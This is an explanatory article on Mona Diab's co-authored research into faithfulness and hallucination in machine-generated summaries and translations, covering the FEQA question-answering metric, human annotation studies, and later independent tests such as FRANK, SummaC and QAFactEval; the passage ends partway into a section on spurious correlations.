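# Mona Diab's research on faithfulness and hallucination in generated text

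## What faithfulness means and what human judges found

Modern programs that summarize or translate text are neural networks. They write fluently, but their output is not always true to the source text. A summary of a news story can name the wrong winner of an election or add a date that appears nowhere in the story, and the reader may have no reason to doubt it. Output is called faithful when its source supports everything in it. Measuring faithfulness became its own research field around 2020, first with human readers and then with software.

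Mona Diab, a computational linguist, co-wrote two of the early papers on faithfulness and hallucination in generated text. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) scores a summary by turning it into questions and checking the answers against the source. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to label each word of a translation or summary as supported or not. Diab is the fourth of its seven authors, and it appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. Her listed affiliation was George Washington University on the first paper, though most of the work was done at Amazon Web Services, according to a footnote, and Facebook AI Research on the second. She has directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon since August 2023 (Carnegie Mellon University, *New LTI Director To Pursue Responsible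 AI at CMU*).

### Faithful, factual, hallucinated

A text is faithful when its source states or implies everything in it. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is truth about the world, and a sentence can have one without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, illustrated this with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly put the election in 2016, but the article gives no year, so on this point the summary is factual but unfaithful.

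Maynez and colleagues call any part of the output that the source doesn't support a hallucination, and they sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts information in the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article presents him as Goldsmith's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds something with no basis in the source, such as the first name "Nigel", which another system gave to Goldsmith. The year 2016 is also extrinsic, although it is true. Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary, while Durmus and colleagues told their annotators to ignore general knowledge and use only the source.

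Diab's two papers define "hallucination" differently. Zhou and colleagues use a broad definition. In their example, a machine translation has "Jerry" where it should have "Mike" and adds the word "happily", which corresponds to nothing in the source. They count both as hallucinations. The FEQA paper's annotation scheme would count only "happily", because it divides unfaithful sentences into hallucinations, whose information is missing from the source, and contradictions, which conflict with the source. The two papers' hallucination rates are therefore not comparable.

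The meaning of "hallucination" has since drifted further. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the term for confidently wrong answers, a definition that doesn't require a source document.

### Why word overlap was not enough

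This research repeatedly uses two news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM has about 287,000 training pairs, each consisting of a CNN or Daily Mail article and its bullet-point highlights. XSum has about 204,000, each consisting of a BBC article and the single sentence that introduced it. In CNN/DM, 12% of the words in the highlights do not appear in the article, compared with 39% of the words in XSum's introductory sentences.

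When the two papers appeared, the usual way to grade a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences it shares with a human-written reference summary. A summary can score well and still get the facts wrong. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, the reference reported that the Indian air force and a Nepalese army medical team had launched a rescue mission after an earthquake. The system wrote that the earthquake had killed them, yet its sentence still overlapped heavily with the reference.

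To test a score like ROUGE, researchers compute its correlation with human judgments. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions. On summaries of 500 XSum articles, Maynez and colleagues measured Spearman correlations, which use the rank order of scores rather than the scores themselves. The variants of ROUGE had correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 with human faithfulness judgments. BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model and so credits near-synonyms, did no better at 0.19. A model that predicts whether one text implies another reached 0.43. A question-answering score that the team assembled for the purpose had the lowest correlation, at 0.04. Durmus and colleagues found correlations of about 0.15 between ROUGE and faithfulness on CNN/DM, and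 no significant correlation on XSum.

The other statistic that comes up constantly is F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's flags that are right) with recall (the share of real errors that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains sixteen hallucinated words and a detector flags ten words, eight of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. F1 can also measure how closely two short answers match, with shared words counted instead of correct flags.

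### The annotation study

Before building their metric, Durmus and colleagues asked people how faithful the output of five existing systems was. The pointer-generator is a recurrent network that can copy words from its source. FastRL first selects sentences and then condenses them, while BottomUp first selects words. TConvS2S, a convolutional network designed for XSum, has no copying mechanism. BertSum builds on BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Four systems ran on CNN/DM and three on XSum, making seven pairings of system and dataset.

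The team randomly drew 1,000 sentences from each pairing, leaving out any that copied a source sentence or a continuous part of one. Such copies are very likely to be faithful, and the team wanted harder cases.

A pilot had shown that crowd workers disagree over nonsensical sentences, such as a report of Chelsea beating Chelsea 5–3, so the team checked whether sentences made sense before asking about faithfulness. Five workers saw each sentence without its source and judged whether it made sense, with incomplete sentences counting as nonsensical. Those who could make sense of it then said whether it was grammatical or had minor flaws. A sentence passed if at least four of the five found it meaningful. The team took 200 passing sentences per pairing and showed each one with its source to five workers, who marked it faithful or unfaithful. Workers who chose "unfaithful" also said whether the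 information was missing from the source or contradicted it.

| Dataset | System | New three-word sequences (%) | Faithfulness score (%) | Annotator agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Pointer-generator | 13.4 | 70.1 | 77.3 |
| CNN/DM | FastRL | 49.7 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| CNN/DM | BottomUp | 42.4 | 64.2 | 76.0 |
| CNN/DM | BertSum | 39.2 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97.1 | 40.3 | 71.6 |
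| XSum | TConvS2S | 98.8 | 39.0 | 69.9 |
| XSum | BertSum | 97.6 | 60.5 | 70.0 |

The faithfulness score is the share of workers who chose "faithful", averaged over the sentences. The two systems tested on both datasets scored far lower on XSum than on CNN/DM, with BertSum falling from 95.0 to 60.5 and the pointer-generator from 70.1 to 40.3. The types of error also differed. On CNN/DM, conflicts with the source were more common, often because a system had spliced two sentences together. One article reported the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and the summary gave that date as the date of her death. On XSum, summaries more often contained invented details. One article described the basketball player Lamar Odom's condition as unknown, but a summary reported that he had been found dead after a helicopter crash in Nevada.

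These scores do not cover everything the systems wrote. On CNN/DM, about 70% of the pointer-generator's sentences were copies of the excluded kind, so its score of 70.1 applies only to the other 30%. If all the copies were faithful, roughly 91% of its output would be faithful, ignoring the nonsensical sentences. On XSum no system copied in this way, so there were no such copies to exclude. The pointer-generator's faithfulness therefore probably dropped more between the datasets than the table suggests.

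Agreement among the workers is a bigger worry. The table gives the share of the five workers who sided with the majority, which can't fall below 60% and would average about 69% if they answered by tossing coins. The XSum figures, between 70 and 72%, are barely higher. Averages over 200 sentences may still show a real difference between datasets, but the verdict on any single XSum sentence is weak evidence, and the team later used those verdicts to evaluate its metric.

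Durmus and colleagues took the low agreement as a sign that people also find errors harder to catch in heavily reworded text. That may be so, but training seems to help a great deal. Maynez and colleagues gave their annotators two pilot rounds before the XSum annotation, and Zhou and colleagues later calculated a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.8 for the annotators' labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained annotators were also harsher. Of the two models included in both studies, they judged only 24.7% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 21.5% of TConvS2S's to be faithful.

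### Is the trade-off inherent?

Durmus and colleagues concluded from the human scores that current models "suffer from an inherent trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness". Abstractiveness is the extent to which a summary uses new wording instead of copying, shown in the table as the share of its three-word sequences that do not occur in the source. "Inherent" is a strong word for this evidence, though a trade-off is plausible because a system that only copies has few chances to go wrong.

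The main comparison is between CNN/DM and XSum, which differ in much more than abstractiveness. Most importantly, XSum's own reference summaries are often unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check them in the same way as the systems' output, and the annotators found hallucinated content in 76.9% of them, nearly all of it extrinsic. The references are the introductory sentences of BBC articles, which often include facts that are missing from the rest of the article. Durmus and colleagues noticed this too, and an appendix to their paper shows a reference that names "Leanne Wood" and gives her post as leader of Plaid Cymru, where the article has only "Ms Wood". A system trained on such pairs learns to add details that aren't in the article. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested hallucinated in 73 to 79% of their summaries, about the same rate as in the references. The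 journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

Comparisons within a dataset do not show a clear trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness either. On CNN/DM, BertSum's sentences had almost three times as many new sequences as the pointer-generator's and scored 25 points higher for faithfulness. FastRL was the most abstractive of the four systems and scored within two points of the pointer-generator. On XSum, all three systems were about equally abstractive, yet their faithfulness scores spanned more than 21 points, so the choice of system evidently mattered a good deal.

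Durmus and He returned to the problem the following year with Ladhak and other colleagues, but without Diab, in *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak et al., 2021). They rejected both earlier datasets, CNN/DM because its references copy too much and XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations. Instead they used Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow, which has one-sentence summaries of instructions. They sorted each dataset's training examples by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source, and divided them into four equal groups. They then trained BART once on each group and once on the full training set, and had three annotators judge each model's output on 200 articles.

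On Gigaword, the model trained on the least extractive quarter of the data produced headlines with 50.3% coverage and a faithfulness score of 71.8%. The next two models scored 79.5% and 86.7% for faithfulness, and the most extractive, with 86.9% coverage, scored 89.2%. The ordering was the same on WikiHow. More rewording went with less faithfulness even when the model and dataset were held fixed, so the 2020 observation was not just an artifact of comparing CNN/DM with XSum. However, coverage is low both when a reference rewords its source and when it adds outside facts, so the least extractive quarter may also have contained the most unsupported references, which could confound the result.

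Ladhak and colleagues plotted the four models by coverage and faithfulness. The resulting curve shows how much faithfulness a system can gain just by copying more, so only a system above the curve has improved in any other way. The ordinary model, trained on all the Gigaword data, fell below the curve, as did two published methods for improving faithfulness. Both methods beat the ordinary model's faithfulness score of 83.3% by three to four points, but they also copied more. One of them did rise above the curve on WikiHow.

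The team then tried to get around the trade-off. For each article they generated a summary with each of the four models, scored the candidates with a classifier trained on their human judgments, and kept the most abstractive one that the classifier accepted as faithful. On Gigaword this selector scored 84.2% for faithfulness with coverage of 64.6%, while the ordinary model scored 83.3% with coverage of 76.1%. A gain of less than one point over 200 headlines means little, but the selector reworded considerably more with no apparent loss of faithfulness, which would not be expected if the trade-off were inherent. When the team selected summaries using the human judgments directly, faithfulness reached 98.0% at 63.6% coverage. That figure is inflated because they used the same judgments to select the summaries and to score them. Even so, for nearly every article at least one of the four models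 had written a headline that annotators accepted as faithful, and it was often not the one that copied most.

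## FEQA: checking a summary by asking questions

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so Durmus and colleagues built a program to approximate it. FEQA (Faithfulness Evaluation with Question Answering) is based on the idea that if a summary is faithful, a question about its content should have the same answer in the source as in the summary. The program needs only the source and the sentence to be checked, not a human-written reference summary.

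### From sentence to score

To choose the phrases to check, FEQA uses a parser to find the noun phrases in a summary sentence and a second tool to find named entities, such as people, places and dates. It then masks these phrases one at a time, and each masked phrase becomes the expected answer to a question.

The language model BART then writes the questions. Durmus and colleagues fine-tuned it on QA2D, a dataset that Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) introduced in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. QA2D was built for turning a question and its answer into a statement, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor." About 95% of its training examples came from *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Durmus and colleagues trained BART to do the reverse, so that "Sally was born in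 1958", with the year marked, becomes "When was Sally born?" This conversion mostly follows the rules of grammar, so they expected it to work on other kinds of text too.

Next, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tries to answer the question by extracting a stretch of text from the source document, without access to the summary. The original SQuAD contains only questions that the passage answers, so a model trained on it always returns some text. A later version adds unanswerable questions, so a model trained on it can return "unanswerable", which FEQA treats as a wrong answer. Durmus and colleagues tried both versions but published a single set of correlations without specifying which version produced it. Their released code uses the original.

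Finally, FEQA compares each extracted answer with the masked phrase, using F1 on their shared words, and takes the average. For a summary sentence with N masked phrases a₁ … a_N, the corresponding questions q₁ … q_N and a source document D:

FEQA = (1/N) × Σ F1(aᵢ, QA(qᵢ, D))

Here QA(qᵢ, D) is the answer the model extracts from the source. A score of 1 means every answer matches its phrase exactly, and 0 means no answer shares any words with its phrase.

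In an example from the paper, a football article reports that Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a Premier League game. One system's summary replaces Ross Wallace with Dean Marney. When FEQA masks "Dean Marney", BART produces the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" and BERT extracts "Ross Wallace" from the article. The two names share no words, so the F1 score is 0 and FEQA detects the error.

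But the other phrases in that sentence also count. Steven Reid appears in both texts, so a question about him would probably earn full marks. Because FEQA averages over phrases, a sentence with one serious error can still score well. Durmus and colleagues published a demonstration with their code, using the article about the world's oldest person, who died after turning 117. The false sentence "The world's oldest person died in 1898" scores 0.67, and a true sentence that says the person died after their 117th birthday scores 0.89. The true sentence scores higher, but nobody could tell from 0.67 alone that the other is false.

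Averaging may not be the only reason for that high score. The article gives 1898 as the year of birth, and a model that has to answer every question may well pick it. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the general weakness that the matching step can count a phrase as correct because it occurs in both texts, even if the contexts differ.

### How a right answer loses marks

Word matching also causes the opposite error. Durmus and colleagues mention a case where one text has "Donald Trump" and the other "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Under the standard rules from *SQuAD*, F1 ignores punctuation, articles and word order. Without its two articles the longer answer has six words, and two of them match. If the longer phrase came from the source, precision is 2/6 and recall is 2/2:

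F1 = 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

The answer is right but gets an F1 of only 0.5. Swapping the two phrases swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. The released code doesn't remove articles, so there the longer answer has eight words and F1 falls to 0.4. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that an abbreviation can score 0 against its full form, as "ACL" does against "Association for Computational Linguistics".

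These penalties fall mainly on summaries that reword their source, which are also the ones where a better metric than word overlap is most needed. Some later versions of the method replace the matching step. *LongSumEval* (2026), which rebuilds the procedure with large language models, can compare answers by the similarity of their embeddings, the numerical representations that a model gives to text. Answers whose similarity falls below a set threshold count as zero.

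### How closely it tracked human judgment

Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA and other metrics, including ROUGE, on 748 CNN/DM sentences and 286 XSum sentences from their annotation study. They correlated each metric's score with the share of workers who had judged the sentence faithful. All the metrics compared the sentence with its source instead of a reference summary.

| Metric | Basis of the score | Pearson correlation, CNN/DM | Pearson correlation, XSum |
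|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared word sequence | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | Shared sequences of up to four words | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Relation extraction | Shared subject–relation–object triples | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Entailment model | Whether the source implies the sentence | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| FEQA | Matching answers to questions | 0.32 | 0.26 |

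FEQA did best on both datasets, and on XSum it was the only metric whose correlation differed significantly from zero. But its higher correlation, 0.32, is still weak. A straight-line prediction from FEQA would account for about 10% of the variance in human scores there, and about 7% on XSum. Part of the rest is noise in the human scores, since the workers barely agreed on XSum sentences, and even a perfect metric would have had a correlation well below 1. Nevertheless, a FEQA score is weak evidence of whether any one sentence is faithful. FEQA might be good enough to rank whole systems by their average scores, but Durmus and colleagues did not test that.

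The XSum result also rests on a fairly small sample of 286 pairs. The annotation study had covered 600 XSum sentences, and the paper gives no reason for using fewer than half here. The 95% confidence interval around FEQA's 0.26 runs from about 0.15 to 0.37, while BERTScore's runs from just below zero to 0.21. FEQA was probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The entailment model's poor result is harder to interpret. Durmus and colleagues attribute it to the model's reliance on word overlap. In one of their examples, an article reports that staff at a Wrexham hospital were under "considerable pressure", and the summary claims that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate". The model gave this unsupported claim an entailment score of 73%. But Maynez and colleagues, working on XSum in the same year, found that entailment was the best of their metrics and question answering the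 worst. The entailment model in the FEQA test was ESIM, a 2017 design that predates BERT, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. Fabbri and colleagues observe that studies comparing the two approaches often used different baseline models and only one dataset, and so reached different conclusions.

### Where the errors came from

Durmus and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen question-answer pairs by hand to find out how reliable each step was. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and correct for the masked phrase. The question-answering model behaved correctly on 78%, meaning it found the right answer when the sentence was faithful and otherwise gave a different answer or none. Most of its mistakes, 14% of cases, were either answering a question that had no answer in the source or missing an answer that was there. It also made more mistakes on long articles.

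In 16% of cases, a correct answer got a lower F1 score because its wording differed. If none of these cases overlapped with the model's own mistakes, FEQA handled only about 62 of the 100 pairs correctly at every step. That would partly explain the modest correlations, since a single sentence yields only a few questions, so one bad result can shift the average a lot.

Durmus and colleagues concluded that FEQA was useful for developing models but limited by the quality of its question-answering component. They advised that the final evaluation of a summarizer still rely on human annotators or on methods that keep people involved.

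### QAGS, the parallel invention

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, developed almost the same method at the same time. Their metric, QAGS, also generates questions from the summary with BART, answers them with BERT and compares the answers by F1. The main difference is that QAGS answers every question from both the source and the summary, while FEQA answers only from the source and takes the masked phrase as the correct answer.

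A badly formed question can lower a FEQA score even when the summary is faithful. Because QAGS answers each question twice, it can filter out some of these questions. It generates up to 100 candidate questions per summary, discards those that its model can't answer from the summary itself, and keeps the 20 most probable. Increasing the number of questions per summary from five to 20 raised the correlation with human judgments on CNN/DM from 0.42 to 0.55.

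The tests behind QAGS's 0.55 and FEQA's 0.32 were too different to rank the two metrics. Wang and colleagues scored whole summaries, including sentences copied from the article, whereas the FEQA test left out copied sentences. On XSum, where QAGS reached only 0.17, Wang and colleagues added the reference sentence back to each article because annotators were struggling with details, such as first names, that appeared only in that sentence.

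Wang and colleagues also looked for errors in 400 questions from XSum summaries and in the model's two answers to each, one from the article and one from the summary. The model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article, but fewer than 2% wrongly from the much shorter summary. In another 8%, both answers were right but F1 did not detect the match. For example, when asked where mummified birds were found, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which have no words in common.

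The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists a high-performing question-answering model as a condition for success, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They tried three versions of BERT whose F1 scores on SQuAD ranged from 76 to 84, and the strongest had the lowest correlation with human judgments on CNN/DM, 0.51 against about 0.55 for the other two. A higher score on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions may not carry over to news articles. Fabbri and colleagues later found that the question generator mattered far more than the answering model, and the best generator they tried was BART trained on QA2D, the combination that FEQA uses.

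Both metrics check only noun phrases and names, so they can miss other errors. Wang and colleagues point out that inserting "not" into "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but hardly changes the word overlap. Questions about noun phrases could miss the change too. If the mask covers "Vancouver", the "not" becomes part of the question, and a model that ignores it will still extract "Vancouver" from the source. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing more varied phrases would catch more kinds of error.

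### What was new

Durmus and colleagues trace the practice of judging summaries with questions to a 1999 evaluation based on whether a summary answers the key questions a reader might have about an article. In later studies, one person wrote the questions and another answered them from the summary.

*A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2017) automated both writing the questions and answering them. It used grammatical rules to turn the source documents into questions, an average of 1,193 for each topic of 25 documents, and scored each summary by the share of questions a program could answer from it. Across ten summarization systems, these scores had a correlation with human content scores of 0.51 to 0.84, depending on the settings, while one version of ROUGE reached 0.93.

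Two metrics from 2019 used fill-in-the-blank questions instead. *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) removed names from the reference summary, such as "Arsenal" from "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0", and measured how many blanks a model could fill after reading the generated summary. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) made the blanks from the source article, so it needed no reference summary.

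In all three methods, the questions come from the source or the reference, and the answers come from the generated summary. This measures whether the summary covers the important content, but an invented detail can go unnoticed because no question is about it. FEQA and QAGS instead take their questions from the generated summary and their answers from the source, so every checked phrase needs support. However, they ignore omissions. A summary that copies one trivial sentence from the article should score close to 1, so these metrics reward copying, the same problem that Ladhak and colleagues later tried to correct for.

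Durmus and colleagues describe their work as "the first to apply automated question generation". That is too broad if taken literally, since Chen and colleagues, whom the FEQA paper cites, had already generated questions by rule. The claim holds in a narrower form, because FEQA replaced blanks and hand-written rules with a trained model that generates ordinary questions, and used them to test faithfulness instead of coverage. QAGS made the same advance. FEQA's own contributions were the reversed use of QA2D, the use of the masked phrase as the expected answer, and a test on sentences that no system had simply copied.

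## How question-based scoring fared in independent tests

FEQA beat every metric that Durmus and colleagues compared it with, but only on sentences from their own annotation study. Other groups soon ran it on new summaries with new annotators, and it did much worse. Later metrics fixed some of its weaknesses, but it remained unclear whether asking questions is a good way to check a summary.

### A correlation that disappeared

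*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) introduced a common test for metrics that had each come with its own data. FRANK contains 2,250 summaries, produced by five systems on 250 CNN/DM articles and four systems on 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test judged each summary sentence against the article. Because the article was the only standard, their judgments measure faithfulness, although the paper calls it "factuality". On average 91% of the workers agreed with the majority, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses, so these labels are much more reliable than FEQA's.

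The summaries came from good and bad systems, and that mixture can mislead. Suppose System A is better than System B, and people and a metric each score four summaries from both:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation is high (0.77) over all eight summaries but exactly zero within System A and within System B. The metric separates A's output from B's, perhaps only because A copies more, but it can't distinguish faithful from unfaithful summaries by the same system.

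Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations. In effect, they took each summary's human score and subtracted the average for its system and dataset, did the same with the metric's score, and correlated what was left.

| Metric | Basis of the score | All | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Questions | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| QAGS | Questions | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| DAE | Entailment of each grammatical link between words | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
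| FactCC | Entailment, learned from artificial errors | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap with the reference summary | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore (precision) | Similarity of word representations | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

FEQA's correlation of 0.00 with human scores has a p-value of 0.83, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Every metric did poorly, but FEQA did worse than even ROUGE-L, which it was supposed to improve on. When Pagnoni and colleagues plotted FEQA's scores against the human ones, the line through all the data sloped upward, but the lines for individual systems were almost flat. They concluded that this "likely indicates" a confounding variable.

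The same confounding may explain why FEQA had correlations of 0.32 and 0.26 in its original test. The CNN/DM sentences there came from four systems. BertSum scored 95% for faithfulness, and the others scored between 64 and 70%. A metric that only gave BertSum's sentences higher marks would have shown a positive correlation. This explanation is a guess, because Durmus and colleagues published correlations for each dataset but not for each system. FRANK also differs from the original test in using whole summaries, including the copied sentences that the FEQA test left out. Pagnoni and colleagues ran the original code, but they describe answering each question from both the article and the summary, which is how QAGS works, not FEQA.

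FEQA's partial correlation of zero means that, on this data, it could not identify which of a system's summaries were wrong, though this does not rule out using it to compare systems by their average scores. When Pagnoni and colleagues recomputed the correlations with one class of error left out at a time, FEQA was negatively related to errors such as a wrong name, action or date, which it had seemed best suited to detect. Because the overall correlation was zero, however, such small differences between error types may be noise.

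### Sorting good summaries from bad

In a second test, *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) combined six annotated datasets, including FRANK, and had each metric label every summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source instead of giving it a score. They graded the metrics by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, however unbalanced the dataset is.

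FEQA scored 58.7%. A crude check that only looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article scored 56.8% and ran more than a thousand times faster. QuestEval, a later question-based metric, scored 69.4%. The team's own entailment-based metric, SummaC-Conv, scored highest at 74.4%.

Entailment performed poorly in the FEQA paper, with correlations near zero. Laban and colleagues attributed such failures largely to the length of the input. Entailment models learn from pairs of single sentences, but earlier studies had given them entire articles. In one example, a model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When the team paired each summary sentence with each document sentence, the highest score for that third sentence was 0.04. SummaC-Conv uses this pairing,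 and a small trained layer combines the scores for each summary sentence into one number. The results also depended on the age of the entailment model. With one that predated BERT, like the model in the FEQA test, the same procedure scored only about 56%.

FEQA's results on the six datasets also support the suspicion about confounding. It scored 69.9% on FRANK and between 53.6 and 61.0% on the other five. FRANK is the only one that mixes CNN/DM with XSum, and Pagnoni and colleagues had found errors in 43% of its CNN/DM summaries and 92% of its XSum summaries. Simply accepting every CNN/DM summary and rejecting every XSum summary would give a balanced accuracy of about 76%, so a metric could beat FEQA's score on FRANK just by recognizing which dataset each summary came from.

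### Rebuilding the metric

Two groups tried to improve the method. QuestEval, by Scialom and colleagues, combines questions about the summary, as in FEQA and QAGS, with questions about the source, which test coverage. Its answering model can also mark a question as unanswerable. For faithfulness, the summary questions worked better alone, which supports FEQA's use of them. Their correlation with human judgments of consistency was 0.47 on a set of CNN/DM summaries, compared with 0.42 for the full metric with its learned question weights. On XSum, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.29.

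Fabbri and colleagues assembled the best version of question-based scoring they could find, QAFactEval. They then changed one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on held-out parts of the SummaC validation data.

| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| Weakest of the alternative answering models | 75.7 |
| BART question generator trained on SQuAD instead of QA2D | 74.3 |
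| No filtering of bad questions | 73.8 |
| No penalty for unanswerable questions | 72.1 |
| F1 instead of a learned comparison of answers | 71.7 |
| Neither filtering nor penalty | 67.4 |
| Questions about named entities only | 66.4 |

The filter drops questions that the model can't answer from the summary, as in QAGS. The penalty sets the score to zero when the source has no answer, even if the model could guess one. To compare answers, Fabbri and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings, which can match answers that are worded differently. FEQA had none of these three features, though it used the best question generator. The generator's questions are clumsy, but they are long (about 17 tokens, against 10 for the others) and reuse most of the summary's wording, which seems to help the answering model find the right passage.

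Durmus and colleagues had expected the method to benefit from "progress in QA", and they blamed the answering model for many of FEQA's errors. Their diagnosis was partly right. In the rebuilt metric, replacing the answering model lowered performance by at most 1.8 points, so better answer extraction brought little. But Fabbri and colleagues kept the same strong model throughout to decide whether a question had an answer at all, and recognizing unanswerable questions added over five points. Failing to recognize them had been the most common mistake in FEQA's own error analysis.

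QAFactEval scored 77.8% on the test data, ahead of QuestEval at 68.2% and the best entailment metric at 75.7%. (Fabbri and colleagues had relabeled one of the six datasets, so these figures don't exactly match the earlier ones.) Adding entailment scores and tuning the combination on human labels raised the result to 79.5%, which suggests that the two approaches catch partly different errors. QAFactEval had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgments on FRANK's CNN/DM summaries. That figure pools summaries from all the systems, so it doesn't show how the metric would do on the stricter test that FEQA failed.

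### Which words are wrong?

A question-based metric's score seems to come with an explanation. If the question about "Dean Marney" gets a different answer from the article, "Dean Marney" must be the error. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) checked whether this holds in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They tested QuestEval and QAFactEval, the two strongest metrics of the type, but not FEQA itself. Their data came from GD21 and CLIFF, two collections in which people had marked the unsupported words in summaries by more recent systems.

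The comparison methods were DAE and exact matching, a trivial rule that treats a content word as supported if it occurs anywhere in the article. The table gives F1 scores for finding unsupported names and noun phrases, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics had checked.

| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DM) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
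| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact matching beat both question-based metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval, on all three sets, although its lead over QAFactEval on GD21 was not statistically significant. But both metrics were better than either baseline at judging whole summaries on GD21, often detecting that a summary contained an error without locating it.

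Kamoi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the questions. In one of their examples, a summary says that the writer has been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years, but the article supports only the matchbox labels, not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" Because the article doesn't mention collecting anything for 15 years, a good answering model returns no answer, and the metric marks the correct phrase as an error. For the flawed XSum summaries in CLIFF, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one extrinsic error like this, copied from the summary. The long questions that helped QAFactEval judge whole summaries make the problem worse because they include more of the summary. This doesn't harm the overall verdict, since a summary with an error should get a low score anyway.

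But inherited errors do not explain all of QAFactEval's mistakes. On CLIFF's CNN/DM summaries, the metric accepted 93% of supported phrases when the question had no inherited errors and 65% when the question contained an extrinsic one. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, the two rates were almost the same, at 65% and 64%. On GD21, the metric accepted only 29% of supported phrases even when the question had no inherited errors, so its rejections in those cases must have had another cause.

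Shorter questions carry over fewer errors from the summary, but they can be too vague. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that names only Cambridgeshire, but several in an article that also lists other counties. To see whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions about phrases in 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions, and fed them to QAFactEval. At every length, their questions were no better at finding errors than the automatically generated ones. Picking the question that gave the best result for each phrase did help, but that requires already knowing which phrases are wrong.

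The three researchers concluded that the framework has fundamental problems and recommended entailment instead. They argued that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is already a weak form of entailment, with an extra answer-matching step that can fail. Their argument is persuasive for locating errors. The experiment with human-written questions is less conclusive than it may sound, because the answering and matching were still automatic and because the good results with hand-picked questions show that a workable question existed for many phrases.

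### Copying as a shortcut

Entailment-based metrics had a weakness too, which the first author of FEQA helped to expose. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examined FactCC and DAE on CNN/DM summaries by 16 systems. It compared both metrics with density, which measures the length of the passages a summary copies from its source. Density does not directly measure faithfulness, since two summaries can copy equally and differ in how faithful they are.

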